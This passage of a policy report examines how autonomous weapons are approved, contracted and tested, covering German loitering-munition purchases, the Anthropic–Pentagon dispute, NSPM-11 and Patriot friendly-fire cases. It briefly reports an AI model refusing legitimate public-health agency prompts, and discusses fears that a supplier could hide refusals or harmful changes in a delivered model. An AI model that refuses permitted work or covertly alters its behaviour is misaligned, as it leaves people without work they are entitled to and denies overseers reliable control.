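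| Average cost per munition | About €63,000 | About €123,000 |
| Spending limit | €1 billion | €1 billion |

The averages may include launchers, training or spare parts, so one munition isn't necessarily twice as expensive as the other. At the HX-2's average cost, Germany could buy almost 400 munitions for €25 million without a vote. That would be enough for a serious attack.

The main figures are consistent across several reports. DroneXL (2026) gives about €269 million for each company, and the news agency dpa's *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026) gives €540 million for the two combined. But osna.fm's *German Bundestag Approves €150 Million to Procure Loitering “Kamikaze” Drones* has a much lower total in its headline and seems to wrongly present the €25 million threshold as the value of each contract.

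The first orders fall under framework agreements, which set terms for later orders without committing the buyer to place them. Großwald values the framework at up to €4.4 billion, for tens of thousands of munitions through 2029. The committee's binding resolution limits purchases to €1 billion per manufacturer, and €2 billion in total, until parliament approves more. According to DroneXL, the agreements run for seven years and the ministry must report on all future spending.

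How much control this gives parliament depends on the exact wording. Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) describes a new vote only for orders above the ceiling. If that is right, the ministry could spend another €730 million with each company before needing another vote. At the first order's average cost, €730 million would buy about 11,600 more HX-2s, nearly three times the original number. Großwald's summary could mean a stricter rule that requires a new vote before any further payment.

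Under another condition, according to osna.fm, the munitions had to meet set qualification standards and the forces' requirements before the ministry could spend the full sum. This gave the companies a strong reason to fix faults. It also means the committee voted before qualification was complete. More than seven months later, on October 2, hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition Systeme mittlerer Reichweite* (2026) reported that the combined qualification of both munitions was nearly finished. Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr* (2026) reported in late September that the first deliveries should start soon. In February, Großwald had reported that they would start in early 2027.

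"Close to finished" describes a milestone, not how often a munition hit the chosen target or what it did when it lost sight of one. Someone judging the purchase would need the qualification standards and the results for each of them. A hit rate measured in clear weather with a working link would be little evidence of how the munition would perform in the conditions in which the brigade might fight.

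The reported conditions cover spending, reporting and qualification. The qualification standards could still include human control, for instance through a test that the munition breaks off its attack when the operator sends an abort command. A minister's promise that a person will decide on every attack binds the supplier only if it appears in the specification or the contract. The committee could enforce it by withholding the next payment until testers had shown that the munition attacks only when a person has decided that it should.

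The committee later approved loitering munitions from a third company, Rheinmetall, for the same brigade. Particle.news' *Germany Approves Rheinmetall Loitering Munitions for Bundeswehr Brigade in Lithuania* describes another staged purchase that starts with a fixed batch. Staged purchases let parliament learn from the early munitions before paying for thousands more, provided it receives the test results with the next funding request.

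### Comparing the three procedures

| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the first approval falls | Before formal development | Early, after a risk assessment at the project's outset | Before the government signs a large contract |
| Who gives it | Three senior defense officials | The project's own organization, a ministry committee, a top civil servant or a minister, depending on the risk | The Bundestag's budget committee |
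| Can it be waived? | Yes, by the deputy secretary in urgent need | Teams can tailor requirements they can't meet | Contracts up to €25 million don't need it |
| What the public can see | The directive, but no list of reviewed weapons | Part 1 of JSP 936 and a summary report, but no list of approved weapons | The committee's agenda and press reports of its votes and conditions |

The columns cover different kinds of decision. American and British approvers are supposed to examine the weapon's design and risks, while German budget politicians decide whether to pay for it and on what terms. The German vote therefore can't replace a technical review, which Germany's armed forces have to carry out themselves.

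Britain can assess a weapon earliest, when a team can still change how it responds to a lost communications link by editing a document. Early assessments have little evidence to draw on, so the later reassessments matter just as much. Germany's committee voted on a weapon that already existed, so it could ask about a concrete design but had less chance to change it. The American procedure requires a second review before fielding, which catches problems that appear during development, but many weapons are exempt.

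The American waiver rule is the easiest to trace because one official grants the waiver and Congress must be told. The accounts of the German purchases don't mention a waiver, but German law might still allow one in an emergency.

The public can learn the most about individual purchases in Germany. The committee's agenda for December 17, 2025, published by the Bundestag (2025) and dated six days earlier, lists submissions by ministry, title and document number. Within two days of the February vote, anyone could read which companies had won and what the spending limits were. Britain publishes more about its method, though Part 2 of JSP 936, which was to contain the framework for assessing ethical risk, does not appear to be generally available. None of the three countries routinely lets outsiders check the evidence that a particular munition stays within its limits.

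### China, Israel and Russia

The public record contains more about how Israel and Russia have reportedly used AI in war than about who approved it. Cole and Wilkinson describe reports that Israel used Lavender, an AI-assisted targeting system, in Gaza, and allegations, which Israel denies, that the system contributed to thousands of civilian deaths. They also report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine. Neither case shows how the system was approved. The Russian drone may have had no review, passed a lenient one, or been used on a mission that its reviewers never considered.

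Additional Protocol I requires its parties, which include China and Russia but not Israel, to review the legality of new weapons. It does not require them to publish the reviews. Even if China, Israel and Russia have published no counterpart to JSP 936, they may have internal procedures, and officials may not follow a procedure that has been published.

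## Writing limits into the supplier's contract

Approval by three officials in Washington or a committee in Berlin binds the government, but the company that builds the weapon has to do only what its contract requires. The design rules in Directive 3000.09 therefore apply to a supplier's engineers only through the contract or the attached specification. A contract is also harder to change than a policy, since the supplier usually has to agree to the change.

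### Five clauses that carry safety limits

The table applies five kinds of clause to the invented munition that loses its radio link.

| Clause | What it might require | What it protects | What the army loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | The army pays for a batch only if sample munitions break off within 15 seconds of losing the link | The behavior described in the requirement | Grounds for rejecting a munition that flies well but attacks the wrong vehicle |
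| Access for testers | Testers may examine the recognition model, its training data and its known errors | An independent judgment of the weapon | A way to learn whether the model was ever trained on ambulances |
| Notice of changes | The supplier reports any retraining 30 days before delivery | The value of earlier test results | Certainty that units hold the version that passed the tests |
| Permitted uses | The munition may attack only listed types of armored vehicle | People the designers did not plan for | A limit that survives a change of commander or policy |
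| Right to stop work | The army may halt deliveries after an unintended engagement | Units, while somebody investigates | Leverage over a supplier that is slow to fix the fault |

Acceptance criteria are the most useful contract terms because they tie safety to payment. If the contract lists only range, speed and hit rate, a munition that also attacks unmarked vehicles can meet every criterion, and the army has to pay for it. Access to training data is cheapest before the army signs the contract, while suppliers are still competing. Afterward, the winner can call the data a trade secret and set its own price for access.

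These two clauses and the notice of changes restrict the supplier. A permitted-use clause can restrict the buyer, and the contract can give either side the right to stop work. A company that learned its munitions were hitting buses could use that right to stop shipments, but the army might then run out of munitions during a war.

### Thirteen federal purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes buyers who signed without some of these protections. The auditors examined 13 purchases: four each from the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three from Veterans Affairs, and two from the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. They read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common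 a problem is. None of the 13 appears to be an autonomous weapon, but two help soldiers find targets. Maven picks out possible targets in imagery for people to assess, and Cyclops improves targeting on the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle.

The Defense Department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials then found they could not hold suppliers accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance measures before they award follow-on contracts, but these measures do not give them a claim over the earlier work.

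The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a similar problem with planning software. To meet a deadline, it ordered the software through an existing contract whose terms did not let it require the supplier to test the product after the award. For another product, FEMA had not obtained the rights to share the model's results with other agencies. A weapon buyer without such rights might be unable to show test results to an allied army that wants the same munition.

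Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed, including the Commerce Department, reported limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Staff on one Veterans Affairs project struggled to write criteria for comparing bids. Officials from the government's standards institute said that no universal tests for AI exist yet, so each buyer has to devise its own. A buyer without experts will probably accept whatever measure of accuracy the supplier proposes. The White House budget office's guidance on buying AI includes one inexpensive protection. It tells agencies to keep the data for independent evaluations away from the supplier, whose engineers could otherwise train a model to pass the test.

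License fees can also affect safety. The Army rejected a proposal for the XM-30's AI software that included fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Any contract with a yearly license should specify whether the targeting software keeps working if a payment is late.

GAO examined purchases by four agencies and found that none systematically recorded what it had learned. For example, FEMA officials noticed that a damage-assessment model performed poorly at distinguishing types of dwelling, but did not document this for colleagues who might use the same supplier. All four agreed to start collecting and sharing lessons, including good contract clauses.

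Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act, as Basumallik and colleagues describe it, requires the Pentagon to establish a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, issue guidelines for evaluating future purchases, and assess major systems by January 2028. A system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year within the department. Recognition software in a munition that only 300 operators use might therefore be exempt from the compulsory assessment, even if its mistakes would be very dangerous.

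### Anthropic's two limits

The best-known dispute over contract terms concerned limits on the buyer. It involved Anthropic, a US company that makes Claude, a general-purpose AI model that analyzes and writes text and can carry out tasks on a computer. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed history, most of it undisputed.

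US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for defense work permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In July 2025, with those limits in force, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The weapons limit concerned a possible future use. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model within an autonomous weapon.

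In the fall of 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy in an AI strategy memo that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

The phrase "any lawful use" matters for autonomous weapons because US law does not ban them, and Directive 3000.09 is only department policy. A supplier that has accepted the phrase has no contractual grounds to object if the department later loosens the directive or waives senior review. The department can still limit itself, and officials can still demand acceptance criteria, access for testers and notice of changes.

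On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

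Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on March 3. On March 4, the department's negotiator wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract.

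### What each side argued

Anthropic defended the limits on technical, legal and moral grounds. Amodei wrote to the department in January that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department conducts operations. In the February 26 statement, he called some uses "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Anthropic also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that abandoning the limits would contradict the company's values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

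The Pentagon's argument was about who makes military decisions. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the case for the designation in a four-page memo. Michael was also the department's negotiator, and he holds one of the three offices that must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. In the memo, he objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in operations, and warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during combat.

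Lin found little evidence for the last two claims. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting, at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. The court record contained no other attempt by Anthropic to join the chain of decisions. Still, a commander under attack should not have to phone a supplier, and the Pentagon had good reason to reject that arrangement. A contract can instead define exceptions in advance.

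Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a Claude model once the department has it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in the next version it delivers.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two procurement laws.

| | District court in California | Court of appeals in Washington, D.C. |
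|---|---|---|
| Procurement law | A statute on supply-chain risk in national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First decision | March 26: blocked the government's measures for the time being | April 8: declined to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Central reason | The government punished criticism and gave Anthropic no chance to respond first | The department could reasonably fear changes to Claude's design |

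The Congressional Research Service wrote that the April decision undid the California injunction, but Lin's order treats that injunction as still in force in August.

Lin accepted that the department may choose its suppliers. She objected to the penalties, which went far beyond ending a contract, and found no concrete reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The appeals court deferred more to the department. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing functions the department considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

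The disagreement depends partly on how much a buyer can learn by testing. The department and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude before it enters use, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If those tests could miss a harmful change by Anthropic, they could also miss one by any other supplier, so replacing Anthropic would not solve the problem. The Pentagon answers that a supplier's trustworthiness matters more when tests are imperfect. Giving testers better access would help in either case, because the buyer would have to take less on trust.

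On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Lin's ruling rejects the wider ban, which would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounting.

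### The terms in NSPM-11

While the dispute was still in court, the White House set terms for all suppliers of national security AI in NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. In the memorandum, the White House blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and calls for a supply chain that nobody can cut during a conflict.

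Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the rule covers having the capability as well as using it, a supplier could break the rule just by building a remote off switch into the invented munition. The grammar leaves unclear whether government approval could permit an off switch or only a modification, so a cautious supplier would get written approval for any function that can stop the weapon. The 15-second limit should cause no difficulty, because the army ordered it.

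The ban on unapproved modification also works as a notice-of-changes clause, which helps testers. But the memorandum does not define "materially". A supplier might consider a small addition to the training data immaterial, even if it changes which vehicles the munition attacks. The contract can settle this by treating every retraining as material.

The rule has a drawback when the supplier is the first to discover a danger. Suppose its engineers find that the latest software mistakes a common type of ambulance for an armored vehicle. The rule bars them from switching the munitions off or sending a correction on their own authority. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give an immediate warning and name an official who can order a stop at any hour.

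NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. An agency can terminate a contract for default, when the supplier has failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Agencies may make exceptions of up to one year for necessary work, but they must report each one to the president's national security and science advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

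It is unclear whether a company could lose its contracts by asking for a permitted-use clause. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm publication, interprets the termination rule as aimed at companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". The memorandum's wording is narrower, since it does not mention such clauses and a contractual promise does not enable anyone to disable a weapon. But an agency could argue that a supplier who can sue over a forbidden use is able to prevent it. A company that depends on defense work may therefore decide not to ask for the clause.

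### Whether a company should set limits on an army

Supporters of supplier limits argue that the maker knows its product's weaknesses best and that the law may lag behind the technology. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability. Without such legislation, a company's refusal may be the only outside restriction on a new use.

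Opponents answer that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". This uncertainty would grow with the number of suppliers. If a munition contained software from five companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to know all five lists before launching it.

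The two sides partly agree. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, and Lin accepts that the department may buy from someone else. If both are right, a limit set by one company protects the public only while its competitors set the same limit. Hegseth had already pointed out that other suppliers had no such concerns. On the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, its rival OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the department. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's reported "safety layer" "safety theater", though he was criticizing a competitor.

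Anthropic's two kinds of objection also call for different clauses. If the supplier objects that a model is too unreliable to choose targets, the contract can permit that use once the model passes an agreed test. The buyer then knows what would lift the limit, and the supplier cannot keep it in place for another reason. No test can remove a moral objection to mass surveillance, so the parties have to accept the limit, change the law or do business with someone else.

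### Enforcing a limit after delivery

A supplier may be unable to enforce even a limit that both sides have signed. Lin found that Anthropic's limits on the department were purely contractual. The company could not see what users asked Claude to do or intervene if they broke the terms. It could refuse to supply the next version, but the version already delivered would keep working unchanged. It could also sue over a breach, but it might not learn of one inside a classified program.

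A neutral inspector could fill part of this gap. The government version of Claude already records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. The contract could let the department's inspector general check them and report only whether a breach had occurred. This arrangement should be compatible with NSPM-11, because it would keep operational secrets from the company and give the company no means of stopping a mission.

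A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests before delivery. These refusals work without any connection to the company, but they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help resolve the problem. A soldier may not have time to wait for such help. The appeals court also thought the department could reasonably fear something close to hidden refusals, so a supplier that trains a model to refuse requests should disclose the refusals and let testers try them.

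The most dependable way for a supplier to limit a weapon is to leave a function out. For example, a company that doesn't want its munition to search for new targets can omit the search software, so the army can't switch it on. The army could still pay another company to add the software, unless the contract forbids changes to the munition. A supplier can't simply leave targeting out of a general-purpose model, because the skills the model needs to describe a photograph or plan a delivery route could also help it find and attack a target.

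## Testing whether the weapon is reliable enough

A contract can require a munition to break off its attack within 15 seconds of losing its link, but the army has to fly the munition and cut the link to learn whether it does. Somebody must also decide how many flights are enough and how closely they should resemble combat.

### Developmental and operational tests

Developmental and operational tests produce different evidence about a weapon. In the United States, both suppliers and the government run developmental tests, but only the government runs operational ones, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

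A developmental tester of the invented munition might cut the radio link at 300, 600 and 900 meters from the target and time the response. The tester keeps the weather, speed and target the same, so that a late response points to a fault in the munition. An operational tester would give the munition to a crew with only the ordinary training, then add jamming, smoke, decoys and an ambulance. The cause of a failure is harder to find in such a trial, but the results are better evidence of what would happen in combat.

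The US services have traditionally completed the main operational test with weapons from the first small production run, so any design fault it reveals is already in finished weapons. Developmental and operational testers can reduce this risk by planning together and sharing data from the start. The government also runs separate live-fire tests to check whether a weapon destroys what it hits and whether equipment survives enemy fire. A munition could do well in these tests and still be poor at choosing the right vehicle.

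The Department of Defense's directive requires realistic tests on every acquisition pathway. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, that it stays within its limits, and that failures are rare and do little harm. Testers must also look for unanticipated behavior and try to hack the weapon.

The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but sets none itself. The director of operational test and evaluation must approve the operational test plans of major programs and of any others placed under that office's oversight. A cheap munition may belong to neither group, in which case the service that wants it also plans the tests.

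### Why target recognition can fail in a new place

Recognition software learns from labeled pictures, but the labels don't specify which features matter. Suppose most of the pictures of armored vehicles come from a muddy exercise area, and most of the pictures of trucks come from paved roads. Mud then helps the software tell the two apart. The software will also do well on new pictures from the same two places, because the coincidence holds there. But it may label an ambulance on a muddy farm track as an armored vehicle.

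The software may also give a wrong label a high confidence score, since engineers tuned those scores on the same pictures. Snow, a new camera, a steeper viewing angle or camouflage nets can cause similar errors. Testers can't tell from a good overall score on the original range which of these changes would cause errors. To find out, they can collect pictures in a different place and season from those the supplier used. They can also change one thing at a time, for instance by parking the same ambulance on mud and on asphalt to see whether the label changes.

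Software with constant error rates can still become dangerous when the mix of vehicles changes. For example, it might recognize 95 percent of armored vehicles and mistake 2 percent of other vehicles for armored ones.

| | Test range | Busy road |
|---|---|---|
| Armored vehicles present | 100 | 10 |
| Other vehicles present | 100 | 990 |
| Armored vehicles flagged | 95 | 9 or 10 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 2 | About 20 |
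| Share of flagged vehicles that are not armored | 2% | About 68% |

About two of every three vehicles the software flags on the road are now the wrong kind, even though the software is no worse than before. A requirement for "95 percent recognition" would not prevent this. The service needs to set a separate limit on false alarms, based on the traffic it expects.

### How many flights are enough

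Suppose the munition attacks the wrong object in a fraction p of its flights. If the flights are independent, the chance of making n flights without a wrong attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below p if a munition with that rate would have had no more than a 5 percent chance of such a flawless run. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 or less and solving for n gives:

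n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When p is small, the number of trials needed is roughly 3/p. A failure during the trials raises that number.

| To show that the failure rate is below | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Weapon trials are often much smaller than this. By the same method, the RAF's 21 hits from 22 Brimstone firings rule out only miss rates above about 20 percent. The RAF may have had other good reasons to trust the missile, such as engineering analysis and tests of its parts, but the firings alone could not show that it rarely missed.

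Much of the gap is due to price. At the HX-2's average cost of about €63,000, using up 299 munitions would cost almost €19 million, and using up 2,995 would cost about €189 million, or 70 percent of the value of Germany's first order from Helsing. Testers can save money by flying an unarmed munition that pulls up before impact, but they then learn nothing about its last second of flight.

The buyer also has to consider how many wrong attacks the rate would produce in use. If an army fires 4,300 munitions, 43 will attack the wrong object at a rate of 1 percent, and about four at 0.1 percent. After 299 flawless flights, the army can be fairly confident that the number will be below 43, but not that it will be as low as four.

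The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If all 299 flights take place on one clear afternoon against the same parked vehicle, they are closer to one trial repeated 299 times, and they don't test how the weapon performs in smoke or snow. An army that wants the same assurance separately for desert, forest, snow and towns needs 299 flawless flights in each, or 1,196 in total.

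A supplier may also want to fix the fault behind a failure and count the earlier successes toward the new version. This is reasonable if the fault was a loose cable. If engineers retrained the recognition software, the earlier flights tested a different product. (Retesting after the weapon enters service raises the same problem.)

### Simulation and realistic trials

A simulator can run 10,000 attacks overnight, including ones that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a bus full of children entering the search area. Testers can also use it to find the conditions most likely to cause trouble, then test those conditions in their few real flights.

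But 10,000 simulated successes cannot replace 2,995 real ones in the formula, because they only measure how the munition behaves under the conditions the programmers modeled. If the programmers left out the way dust scatters light, every run will leave it out. To learn how far to trust a simulator, testers should record its predictions for a set of real flights before making them, then compare the results. If those flights all take place in clear weather, the comparison does not show whether the simulator is accurate in fog.

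GAO recommends wider use of digital twins, virtual copies of a particular weapon that engineers can test alongside the real one. In its 2026 annual assessment, GAO found that few programs had built a digital twin that fully met its standards.

Real trials can be misleading too. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* recounts the limits that a July 1988 GAO review found in sea trials of the Aegis combat system, which tracks and helps engage aircraft from US warships. Threats came only from a predictable area, and aircraft leaving the immediate test area alerted crews that an attack was about to begin. Crews tested this way get little practice in recognizing when there is no attack. Earlier that July, the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* had mistaken an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

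Trials can also be too short. In 1991 a Patriot air defense system failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's software had a timing error that grew the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they had not prioritized it because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A test lasting a few hours could have missed the error because it took several days to become serious.

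### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is also the best-documented case of a highly automated weapon killing people on its own side. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its software classifies them, and its missiles intercept them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under today's US definitions.

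In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard. Safeguard was built in the Cold War to fight incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and friendly aircraft are easier to mistake for threats. When the Army first issued Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because crews had too little time to handle each step of intercepting a ballistic missile by hand. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the system and then cut the training and experience of its crews.

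In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission. A Patriot battery's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They fired in self-defense and killed both men in the Tornado.

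Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any shot. About a week later, the software falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of interference between radars. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

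Between these two events, a US F-16 pilot whose aircraft had been locked on to by a Patriot radar fired at the battery and destroyed its radar, without casualties. Ding includes this event and counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts only Patriot's own shots and arrives at two in 11. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

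The other nine engagements were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defense secretary, judged eight successful and the ninth probably so. Patriot would therefore have scored very well on a test of how well it stopped ballistic missiles. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. With that many flights, even a very low rate of false alarms would have produced many of them.

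Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500. To show by random trials that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 61,000 flights past a Patriot battery without an error. But a descending aircraft that doesn't answer the electronic query is much more likely to cause an error than an average flight, so testers who deliberately set up that situation instead might have seen the fault within a few attempts.

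### What the tests had found, and what the crews knew

According to Hawley's 2007 report, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's software could misclassify what it tracked. Engineers did not fully correct the fault in later versions, and the training courses and operating procedures never included a warning about it. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic query system had also performed poorly in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a proper fix.

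So crews went to war trusting software that testers had reason to doubt. The Army had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The Army's inquiry criticized their training as "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a low standard. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to track all the aircraft around them.

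Automation made this harder to correct in the moment. A general at the Army's air defense school described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An operator who watches a screen for hours while the software does the work gets out of practice and loses focus, then has to understand an unusual situation immediately.

The British inquiry found causes besides the software. The table lists most of the contributory factors in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The right-hand column is an inference about which check might have caught each one.

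| Contributory factor | What might have caught it |
|---|---|
| The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to fit a descending jet | A trial with friendly aircraft descending toward a battery |
| Crews learned to fire early, not to spot false alarms | An operational test that included false alarms |
| The rules let the battery fire at such a track in self-defense | A rehearsal of the rules with realistic tracks |
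| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | A readiness check before deployment |
| The battery lacked the codes for one type of electronic query | The same readiness check |
| The Tornado's reply system had failed without warning the crew | A test of the aircraft's equipment |
| Return routes ignored where the Patriot batteries were | A joint exercise by air and ground forces |

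Testing Patriot alone, with all its equipment in place and every aircraft replying correctly, would have missed most of this list. The board also thought that the Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The board estimated that the crew had about a minute, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than 10 seconds.

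The Army upgraded the software and tested it again around 2006. Hawley, who helped evaluate that test, saw errors like those of 2003 recur "all-too-frequently". The test crews had not reached the required standard, so organizers rewrote events to avoid the crews' weaknesses. Hawley borrows GAO's term "hollow test" for an exercise that meets the requirement to test without producing new knowledge about the weapon. If an untrained crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, testers can't tell whether the crew, the software or both caused the error.

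The request to release the upgrade mostly omitted these problems. The Army's evaluators could demand a repair plan for faulty equipment as a condition of release, but they had no authority to make the training command fix its courses. Ten years later, according to the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, the Army was still testing a Patriot upgrade meant in part to reduce false tracks and improve identification.

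### Whether the way software is bought explains the accidents

Ding argues that accidents like these begin years earlier, in the way armed forces buy software. Officials fix the requirements, a contractor writes the code, and operators first use it near the end, when changing the design is expensive. Engineers call this sequence a waterfall because information passes only from earlier stages to later ones. It can lead to accidents in three ways: confusing controls remain when the system enters service, designers don't learn how crews will use it, and known faults stay because it is too late to remove them.

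Ding compares this explanation with two older ones. According to normal accidents theory, failures are unavoidable in systems whose many parts interact quickly. In high reliability theory, experienced, cautious organizations can prevent most of them. Ding examines the *Vincennes*, the Patriot incidents, a 2017 collision involving the destroyer *John S. McCain*, and a success, the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. He searches declassified records and interviews on each case for evidence that his theory predicts and the others don't.

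Much of what went wrong with the Patriot was neither new nor hidden from the Army, which supports Ding on one important point against rival theories that emphasize surprise or poor operators. Hawley also complained of an "irreversible waterfall", in which most of the serious evaluation came when the design was nearly finished. His complaint doesn't separately confirm Ding's account, because Ding's Patriot case relies heavily on Hawley's writing and an interview with him.

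The British findings fit the theory less well. Ding attributes the identification problem to technology developed by Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, but the board found that the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power. Better Patriot software could have made the Tornado's failure to reply less dangerous, but could not have prevented it. A different way of developing software also would not have delivered the battery's radios or moved the return route.

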